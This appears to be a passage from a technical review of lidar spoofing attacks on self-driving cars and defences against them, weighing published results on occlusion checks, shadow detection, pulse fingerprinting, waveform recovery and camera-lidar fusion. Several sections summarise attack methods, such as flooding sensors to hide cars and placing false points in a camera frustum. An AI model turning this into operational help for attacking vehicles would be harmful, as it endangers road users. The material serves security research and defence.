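A solid car blocks laser pulses, so a lidar should detect almost nothing inside or directly behind it. Sun and colleagues used this principle, known as occlusion, in a program called CARLO, which checks each vehicle after the detector has drawn a box around it. CARLO calculates two quantities:

free-space share = cells in the box that a pulse has crossed / all cells in the box

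penetration share = points behind the box / all points in the same direction

The cells are cubes with sides of 25 centimetres. Both shares should be low for a real car and high for a sparse false one. The free-space share separated the two clearly but took about 100 milliseconds per vehicle to calculate. The penetration share took 5 milliseconds but left some cases in doubt, partly because of points from the ground. CARLO therefore calculates the penetration share first and the free-space share only for doubtful cases, which reduces the average to 8.5 milliseconds.

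The team's other defence, sequential view fusion (SVF), changes the detector itself. From the sensor's viewpoint, the points of a real car form a cluster, while injected points lie scattered among points from whatever is behind them. SVF uses this view to estimate how likely each point is to belong to a vehicle and passes the estimates to an ordinary detector, which the manufacturer has to retrain to use them.

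The table shows the attack's average success rate and how accurately two detectors find real cars that are moderately difficult to detect, measured by KITTI's standard score.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy of PointPillars | Accuracy of PointRCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 80% | 76.9% | 78.6% |
| CARLO | 5.5% | 78.6% | 78.6% |
| SVF | 2.3% | 74.1% | 76.6% |

CARLO slightly improved one detector by removing some of the detector's ordinary mistakes, such as a flower bed detected as a vehicle. This could matter more in daily traffic than protection against laser attacks. SVF stopped more attacks but lowered accuracy by two to three points, so the paper's claim that it does not sacrifice performance is overstated.

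CARLO also rejected some real vehicles, an error that deserves more attention than the paper gives it. Up to 0.5% of the objects it flagged as false were real. The researchers had added a false vehicle to every scan. If CARLO flagged about one object per scan as false, a 0.5% error rate means it rejected a real vehicle about once every 200 scans, or every 20 seconds at ten scans a second.

Sun and colleagues found that all these vehicles were at least 40 metres away and concluded that the errors would not affect the car's immediate behaviour. That conclusion is reasonable in a city, where a car at 50 km/h can stop in about 11 metres. But at 108 km/h, hard braking takes about 50 metres, so a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead is too close. Tracking would normally make up for one missed scan, but not for a long series of them.

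The researchers tested both defences with attacks designed by someone who knows how the defences work. Against CARLO, they searched for patterns that would make the detector draw a smaller box, with less free space inside. Against SVF, they tried to make the injected points look like part of a car from the sensor's viewpoint. Neither attack worked, but the same team designed the attacks and the defences, and it accepts that others may find stronger attacks.

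A more serious problem is that both defences assume a weak laser. Sun and colleagues write that if an attacker could inject about 1,500 points in a realistic pattern, software could no longer tell a false car from a real one, and braking would be the safer response. In 2025, Sato's team injected more than 1,000 points into the scans of a moving car to create a false wall 20 to 30 metres away. Real cars 20 to 25 metres away returned only about 208 points on average in the KITTI data, so a modern attacker can inject enough points to avoid making a false car suspiciously sparse. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (Kim and Kaur, 2024) also concludes that existing defences often fall short.

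### Looking for an object's shadow

CARLO's method is less suitable for pedestrians than for cars. A box around a car contains about 700 of CARLO's cells, but one around a pedestrian contains only about 40, and a few dozen points can fill most of those. In *Shadow-Catcher*, Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020) ran CARLO's free-space check on 60 pedestrians, once with all their points and once with only 60 points each. The results overlapped so much that the check could not separate real pedestrians from sparse false ones. Pedestrians are also easier to fake, since real ones in the KITTI data returned only about 200 points on average.

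The team's own program, Shadow-Catcher, examines the area behind an object. A solid object casts a lidar shadow, an area where the sensor records no points because the object blocks its pulses. The shadow's length follows the formula given earlier for a flat road picture that imitates a solid object, with the sensor in place of the camera. A sensor 1.7 metres above the road would record a shadow about 11 metres long behind a one-metre-tall object 8 metres away. The researchers examined 607 real objects by eye and found shadows behind 98% of them, and behind 91% of the pedestrians.

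Injected points also leave gaps behind them, because the lidar usually keeps only the strongest echo in each direction. But an attacker who can inject 200 points cannot replace every echo near the car. The remaining pulses pass through the false object, hit the road behind it and produce points where a real object would cast a shadow.

Real shadows also contain a few stray points, so Shadow-Catcher gives each point a weight:

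weight = 0.5^(*s*/*α*) × 0.5^(*m*/*α*)

Here *s* rises from 0 next to the object to 1 at the far end of the shadow, *m* rises from 0 on the centre line to 1 at the edge, and *α* controls how quickly the weight falls. The program averages the weights and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. It treats a shadow as suspicious if the score exceeds 0.2.

This score depends on where the points lie, not on how many there are, so a single injected point in the middle of a real pedestrian's shadow could make the pedestrian look false. To prevent this, a second stage checks for clusters of points, which are common behind false objects and rare behind real ones.

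The researchers added false cars, pedestrians and cyclists to 600 recorded scans, all 5 to 8 metres from the car. The first stage detected 94% of them but wrongly flagged 6.9% of real objects as false. An average scan contains about five objects, so roughly 30% of scans would have at least one false alarm. The second stage should correct many of these errors, and it was 96% accurate in a separate test. The team does not give a false-alarm rate for the two stages together.

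Most false alarms occurred when a larger object behind the real one returned points from the shadow area. Hau and colleagues consider this less dangerous because the program will accept the larger object. But if a pedestrian stands in front of a parked lorry, a car that plans to stop just short of the lorry will still hit the pedestrian.

They also tested Shadow-Catcher against an attacker who knew every detail of it and tried to make real objects look false. The attacker needed at least 200 points to fool the second stage, and 200 was the most that the best laser of the time could inject.

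The check works only within about 10 metres. Farther away, the lidar records so few points on the road that 200 injected points can produce a convincing shadow. Sato's false wall was several metres wide at a distance of 50 metres, far outside this range. The researchers concede that no such defence would work if attackers could match the sensor's point density.

### When a defence against false objects hides real ones

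*Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau and Demetriou, 2022) uses the same principle to find hidden objects. Its software searches for shadows and then for the objects that cast them. This can reveal an object that the detector missed, if some of the object's points remain.

Another research team later erased all the points of 80 pedestrians and vehicles from recorded scans. The shadow search found none of them, because nothing remained in front of the shadows. The team then changed the search to flag any large shadow without an object. This version detected 91% of the attacks but raised a false alarm in 17.5% of normal cases.

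The same team found that CARLO could help an attacker. When a removal attack left a few points of a real pedestrian, the detector sometimes still found the person, but CARLO rejected the detection as having too few points for a solid object. With CARLO running, the attacker had to erase only 2.7 degrees of the view to hide a pedestrian, compared with 3.3 degrees without it. The difference is small, but it shows that software designed to remove false objects should not make the final decision on whether to brake.

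Occlusion and shadow checks would probably accept a reflection as a real object, although none of these studies tested reflections. The mirror image of a van has the same shape and point density as the van, and it casts a shadow because the reflected pulses stop at the van's surface.

### Checks over time

Software can also compare successive scans. A real vehicle follows a continuous path, so one that suddenly appears 6 metres ahead on an open road is suspicious. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) reports that checking how detected objects move found more than 98% of false cars on average. *ADoPT* (2023) compares individual points instead of whole objects, and reports more detections and fewer false alarms than earlier methods.

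*ADoPT* currently covers false objects injected in a single scan. These attacks are the least likely to make a car brake, because trackers commonly wait for several detections. The paper suggests that the method could also stop longer attacks by deleting the false points immediately, so that the software compares each new scan with a clean one. This would work only if the method detected the object in the first scan. An attacker who knew about the check could start the false object far away and let it approach at a believable speed, as Sato's stationary wall did.

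Objects can also appear suddenly without an attack. A child who runs out from behind a parked van appears at close range with no earlier track. The software would have to determine quickly that the van had been hiding the child.

Waiting for more evidence costs distance. A car that waits for time *t* at speed *v* travels *v* × *t* metres before it brakes. If immediate braking at deceleration *a* would have stopped it just short of a real obstacle, it now hits the obstacle at this speed:

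impact speed = √(2 × *a* × *v* × *t*)

The table assumes a deceleration of 9 m/s².

| Wait | What the time allows | Distance and impact speed at 14 m/s | Distance and impact speed at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 s | Three camera frames at 20 a second | 2.1 m, 22 km/h | 4.5 m, 32 km/h |
| 0.22 s | One EyeDAS decision | 3.1 m, 27 km/h | 6.6 m, 39 km/h |
| 0.5 s | Five lidar scans at ten a second | 7 m, 40 km/h | 15 m, 59 km/h |

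At motorway speed, a car travels 15 metres during a half-second delay, which can turn a near miss into a serious collision. The same delay may do no harm when the obstacle is far away, so a sensible design would allow more time for distant objects than for close ones.

The car can also brake gently while the software checks. If it slows at 3 m/s² during the half second, its stopping distance grows by about 10 metres instead of 15. If the object is not real, the car has slowed by about 5 km/h, slightly less than the Model X slowed for the projected pedestrian in 2020.

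## Protected sensors and the comparison of several sensors

Every software check takes time, during which the car keeps moving. A sensor that rejects a foreign pulse before recording a point avoids this delay. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) lists several such ideas from Shin and colleagues' 2017 work, including random pulse shapes, a narrower receiving angle and multiple sensors with overlapping views. Some newer lidars randomise their timing or give their pulses a pattern, so researchers can test how well these ideas work.

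### How a lidar rejects foreign pulses

Timing randomisation varies when a lidar fires so that an attacker cannot predict it. If the sensor fires 100 nanoseconds earlier or later than the attacker expected, a false point moves 15 metres along the line of sight. The error differs with each firing, so points meant to form the flat back of a car are scattered in front of it and behind it. The attacker can still add points but loses control over their arrangement.

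Pulse fingerprinting sends pulses in a pattern so that the sensor can recognise its own echoes. In a simple version, the sensor sends two pulses, for example 300 nanoseconds apart, and ignores single pulses and pairs with a different gap. But an attacker who floods the receiver with pulses will produce some matching pairs by chance.

### Nine lidars compared

Most earlier laser attacks had used a single sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, a study presented at the NDSS conference in 2024, examined nine lidars, three older Velodyne models and six newer sensors from other manufacturers. They report point counts for seven of them:

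| Sensor | Protection | False points injected | Real points removed by flooding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | 5,358 |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | None, but fires two lasers at once | 9,711 | 8,778 |
| Livox Horizon | Timing randomisation | 19,182 | About 19,200 |
| Robosense Helios | Timing randomisation | 3,203 | 4,108 |
| Intel L515 | Timing randomisation | 321 | About 206,000 |
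| Ouster OS1-32 | Timing randomisation | 28 | 28 |
| Hesai XT32 | Pulse fingerprinting | 113 | 113 |

A high count of false points does not mean that an attacker can create a convincing object. The Horizon recorded the most, but its random timing scattered them so widely that the scan became noise and the shape of the laboratory disappeared. The Ouster's low count is weak evidence of protection, because this sensor uses an unusual wavelength and the researchers had no suitable laser.

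The team could place points in a chosen shape only on the VLP-16. They produced letters, a car and a person, with typical errors of about 10 centimetres within a scan and 35 centimetres between scans. On the VLP-32c, each false point came with a second one at the same distance, because one attacking pulse reached both active receivers. Attacks that rely on a precise pattern, such as those of Cao's and Sun's teams, therefore apply to fewer sensors than their results suggest. A crude wall of points needs less control, and the later tests on a moving car produced one on a VLP-32c.

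The researchers measured these counts on real sensors but simulated the effect on object detectors. They placed a false vehicle in recorded road scenes at 15 distances, up to 14 metres ahead, and moved each of its points by a random amount based on the timing they had measured. They counted a success if the detector reported any object that overlapped the false vehicle, however slightly.

Without timing randomisation, five detectors trained on the KITTI data accepted the false vehicle as real in 80% to 100% of cases. With randomisation, their average rates fell to between 16% and 34%. The training data mattered more than the detector's design. One design accepted the false vehicle with scattered points in 10% of cases when trained on data for Baidu's Apollo and in 100% when trained on nuScenes, another public collection of driving data. The nuScenes version could detect a vehicle from as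 few as 10 points, so scattering the points made no difference.

That sensitivity has a benefit, because it is harder to hide a real vehicle from a detector that needs only a few points to recognize one. In the removal tests, the training sets ranked in roughly the reverse of their order in the tests with false vehicles. A manufacturer that retrains its detector to resist false vehicles may therefore make real ones easier to hide.

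The simulated scatter may also be too strong. Sato and colleagues measured a typical timing variation of 5 nanoseconds on the Helios, which is 0.75 metres by their formula, but they simulated 1.5 metres. Their distances for the other randomised sensors are also about twice what the formula gives. The difference hardly matters for a sensor that scatters points over tens of metres, but the Helios may protect a car less well than the results suggest.

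In simulation, fingerprinting lowered the success rate of injection attacks by only 3% on average. However, the simulation favoured the attacker by assuming that 100 false points could all be placed on the surface of a vehicle. The real XT32 recorded 113 false points when the researchers flooded it with pulses, but they did not show that they could control where the points appeared in this way. The test is therefore better evidence that detectors accept vehicles made up of few points, as Sun's team had already found, than that fingerprinting fails.

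### Why removal is harder to stop

Scattering the false points does not stop an attacker from hiding real objects, because hiding an object does not require placing points precisely. In an outdoor test, researchers flooded a lidar with rapid pulses and hid five real cars from Apollo's detector for more than 10 seconds.

They then used a driving simulator in which Apollo drove a car approaching another at 40 km/h. The attack began at one of seven distances between 10 and 20 metres, with ten trials at each. The car crashed in 51 of the 70 trials with the unprotected VLP-16, and also in 51 with the Helios, which randomises its timing. It never crashed with the fingerprinted XT32.

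Sato and colleagues nevertheless rate timing randomisation as highly effective against removal, because it reduced the success rate in individual scans by 35% on average. Their own driving simulation gives reason to doubt that rating, since in one trial with the Helios the software briefly detected the car ahead, lost it again and drove into it. The evidence for the XT32 is much stronger. It had no crashes in 70 trials, which puts the true crash rate for this attack below about 4%. Those trials did not test the adaptive attack of 2025, which hid a pedestrian from a fingerprinted lidar.

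A longer pattern would be harder to match by chance, but eye safety limits the light a lidar can emit. If the sensor divides the same energy among *N* pulses, its range shrinks:

new range = old range / √*N*

A sensor that reaches 200 metres with one pulse would reach about 141 metres with two and 100 metres with four. Sato and colleagues suggest looking for patterns that need few pulses, or using a wavelength less harmful to the eye. For now they recommend timing randomisation as the less demanding measure. This is sound advice against phantoms, but randomisation leaves most of the removal problem unsolved.

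### Recovering the real echoes

After each pulse, a lidar's receiver measures the full waveform, which is how the returning light varies over time. The sensor normally keeps only the strongest peak and discards the rest. When an attacker floods the sensor, the strongest peak is usually false, but the full waveform still contains the real echo. In *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) use the full waveform to rebuild the scene.

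The method relies on sensors that fire several lasers at once in different directions. The attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so it leaves the same pattern at every active receiver. Real echoes differ from one receiver to the next because they come from objects at different distances. A neural network marks the attacker's pulses, the program deletes them, and the strongest remaining peak gives the distance.

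In simulated attacks on public driving data, the method put 83% to 90% of points within half a metre of their true distance when at least four lasers fired together, and 68% to 73% when one fired at a time, so comparing receivers helps. Without a defence, only about 3% of points were that close.

The researchers also attacked a production-ready lidar developed with a manufacturer. The method recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles in stationary scenes and 73% in driving scenes, at speeds of up to 30.5 km/h. The network had trained only on simulated attacks, but these results come from physical tests. Tracking could make up for the remaining misses if they were scattered, but not if many came in a row. The program processed 32 scans a second, which is fast enough for a car, but it needed a high-end desktop graphics card.

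Yoshida and colleagues address missed objects and did not test injected walls or vehicles. The same cue might expose them, because the attacker's pulses would again reach every active receiver. It would not expose a mirror image, which is made of the sensor's own echoes and varies between receivers as a real scene does.

In October 2026, Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, described a lidar chip with a stronger fingerprint. For each measurement, the lidar sends two pulses with a random gap and a random ratio of brightness. It accepts a pair of echoes only if both values are close to those it sent:

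difference in gap ≤ *τ* and difference in brightness ratio ≤ *ε*

Distance and dark surfaces weaken both pulses equally, so their brightness ratio stays the same. Checking this ratio as well as the gap makes a false match less likely. In a hypothetical flood of 100 pairs of pulses, each with a 1% chance of matching the gap, the chance of at least one match is 63%. If only one pair in 20 also has the right brightness ratio, the chance that any pair passes both tests is about 5%.

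In the laboratory, 73% of the test scene's points survived an attack with the fingerprint on, including the outline of a pedestrian 40 metres away, while none survived without it. The attack and the recorded light were physical, but the researchers applied the brightness check afterwards to stored data, rather than on the chip as the echoes arrived. The data came from two scans under attack, with the laser at different strengths. The team still has to demonstrate the complete defence in real time and outdoors.

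Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge that a relay of the lidar's own pulses would need a different defence. A device that copies both the gap and the brightness ratio could still create false points, though only farther away than the device itself. Malicious code inside a lidar would bypass all of these protections. Hallyburton and Pajic (2026), in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, developed such code with the manufacturer's support and used it to make a test vehicle swerve for false obstacles and hit a real one, although its cameras were working normally.

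### When two sensors disagree

Protecting the lidar does not help against an image of a pedestrian projected onto the road, because that phantom fools the camera. Comparing data from the two sensors can expose false objects in either, but the software needs a rule for cases when only one sensor detects an obstacle. It can brake if either sensor detects something, brake only if both do, or give more weight to the sensor that is more reliable in the current conditions.

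Suppose that the camera wrongly reports an obstacle in 2 of every 1,000 empty scenes and the lidar in 1. The camera misses 20 of every 1,000 real obstacles and the lidar misses 10. If their errors are independent, the two simplest rules give:

- Brake if either detects an obstacle: the false rates add up almost exactly, and the miss rates multiply.
- Brake only if both detect it: the false rates multiply, and the miss rates add up almost exactly.

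| Rule | False braking per 1,000 empty scenes | Missed per 1,000 real obstacles | Pedestrian projected for the camera | False wall in the lidar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake if either detects it | 3 | 0.2 | Brakes | Brakes |
| Brake only if both detect it | 0.002 | 30 | Does not brake | Does not brake |
| Give the lidar more weight | 1 | 10 | Does not brake | Brakes |

The rates are invented, but the pattern is general. Requiring the sensors to agree almost eliminates false braking, but in this example it misses 150 times as many real obstacles as the most cautious rule. Few manufacturers could accept that many misses in emergency braking. The Tesla that braked for a projected pedestrian in 2020 had radar, so it evidently did not always require its sensors to agree before braking.

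If each sensor reports only yes or no, weighing two of them means following the more accurate one whenever they disagree, so the third row repeats the lidar's error rates. Weighing becomes more useful when the sensors report how confident they are. A clear camera image can then outweigh a few weak lidar points, and the software can give the camera less weight at night. It can also use different rules for different objects, since only the camera can read a road sign.

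The table's lowest figure, 0.002, relies heavily on the assumption that the sensors' errors are independent. A shop window can violate that assumption without an attacker, because it reflects both visible light and laser pulses. The camera and lidar may then both show a false van behind the glass, in the same direction. An attacker can also create matching errors.

### False lidar points that match the camera's view

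Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, first inserted false vehicles into recorded lidar data without regard to the camera. Three of four fusion systems generally accepted them in fewer than 5% of cases, because the camera showed no car there. The fourth was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack. Fusion therefore gave good protection, without any special defence, against the kind of attack that had fooled lidar-only detectors.

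The researchers then placed the false points in line with a real car. A single camera frame does not determine an object's distance, so the same rectangle in the picture could come from anywhere in a frustum, a pyramid-shaped region that widens as it extends from the camera through the real car. False lidar points anywhere in this region match the rectangle that the camera software has labelled "car".

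In one example, a real car 25 metres away returned 238 lidar points. The researchers added 20 randomly arranged points, on average 7 metres behind the car. The fusion system reported a car at the false position and none at the real one. It used the camera to find the car and the lidar to measure its distance, and the camera could not show that the distance was wrong.

The team simulated more than 75 million variations on KITTI data. Almost every real car 15 to 40 metres away allowed at least one successful false object in each of the seven detectors, three of which used lidar alone. The researchers varied the number of false points and their distance for each car, and counted the car as vulnerable if any combination worked. A real attacker would have to choose one combination in advance, so the result does not mean that nearly 100% of attacks would succeed. But the number of points was seldom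 an obstacle, since the smallest successful attack needed fewer than 20 on average for nearly all detectors.

Software that checks lidar data for physical inconsistencies did little to help. CARLO accepted more than 99% of the successful false objects in the fusion systems. Shadow-Catcher accepted 58% to 91% of them and rejected at least 64% of real objects, far more than its developers had reported. Hallyburton and colleagues had to rebuild Shadow-Catcher, but they also tested it with boxes from a detector, the only kind a car on the road has, whereas its developers had used boxes drawn by people.

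To test the effect on driving, the researchers recorded a simulated drive behind another car, added false points between the two, and ran the data through the Apollo software, which ordered an emergency stop. They then replayed its commands in the simulator, so the test covers one scene without continuous interaction between car and attacker. In another simulation, false points that moved steadily away made the car ahead seem to accelerate. A cruise control relying on that estimate would speed up and close in on the real car, missing a real danger instead of braking for a phantom.

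The physical evidence is more limited. Using a stationary laser behind a parked car, the team moved a cluster of points nearer to and farther from a stationary VLP-16 lidar, keeping the points within the frustum. The test shows that the geometry works on this sensor, but a lidar with random timing would scatter the points over a range of distances. Nobody drove a car with fusion software towards the points.

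A second way to measure distance would make the attack much harder. Two cameras side by side can measure distance from the difference between their pictures, and radar measures it directly. Apparent size is a weaker check. If the car in the example were really 32 metres away, it would have to be about 2.3 metres wide instead of 1.8 to fill the same part of the picture, and many lorries are wider than that.

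### Cameras alone or several sensors

Tesla's argument for using only cameras starts from the problem that sensors can disagree. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, argued on Twitter in April 2021 that cameras are much more precise than radar, so it is better to concentrate on vision than to combine the two. In August 2025 he wrote on X, formerly Twitter, that lidar and radar reduce safety because the car must decide which sensor to rely on. He added that Tesla had switched off its radars to make its cars safer.

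Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, supported this argument with examples in a conference talk in June 2021. In one, a car approached a bridge, and the radar detected a stationary object but could not determine that it was overhead. Tesla's older software, which combined radar and cameras, slowed the car, while the newer camera-only software did not. This is relevant evidence about phantom braking, because a poor second sensor can add false objects faster than the software can reject them. But Tesla chose the examples, and the two versions differed in more than their use of radar.

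Companies that combine sensors consider disagreement between them useful information. In August 2024, Waymo described its sixth-generation robotaxi system as having 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars with overlapping views, intended to work by day and night and in varied weather. Charlie Miller, speaking for Cruise in 2020, made the argument most relevant to phantoms, that a lidar measures the distance to a surface regardless of the picture on it. A car with only cameras also has to choose between possible explanations of what they record, but it has no separate measurement to show that its choice is wrong.

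The drawback Musk objected to is still real, because each added sensor introduces its own false objects. A camera-only car cannot brake for a false wall or mirror image that exists only in lidar data. A car with both sensors can reject these errors, but only if its software sometimes relies on the camera over the lidar, and the frustum attack exploits that reliance.

Much of the other evidence in the dispute concerns real objects that cars fail to detect. Tests with painted walls in 2025 examined whether a camera-only Tesla would stop for a real obstacle. Flooding attacks and the recovery of jammed scans concern real objects that disappear from lidar data. This evidence matters for the choice of sensors, but it does not show which car brakes less often for objects that are not there. Complaints to NHTSA do concern false braking. They rose sharply in the months after Tesla began removing radar,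 but fell in later years although Tesla had not brought it back, so they cannot be used to separate the effect of the sensors from that of the software.

No one appears to have published a direct comparison of a camera-only car and a car with several sensors approaching the same projected pedestrian, mirror and solid dummy. The dummy would be essential, because without it a car that ignored every obstacle would get a perfect score.
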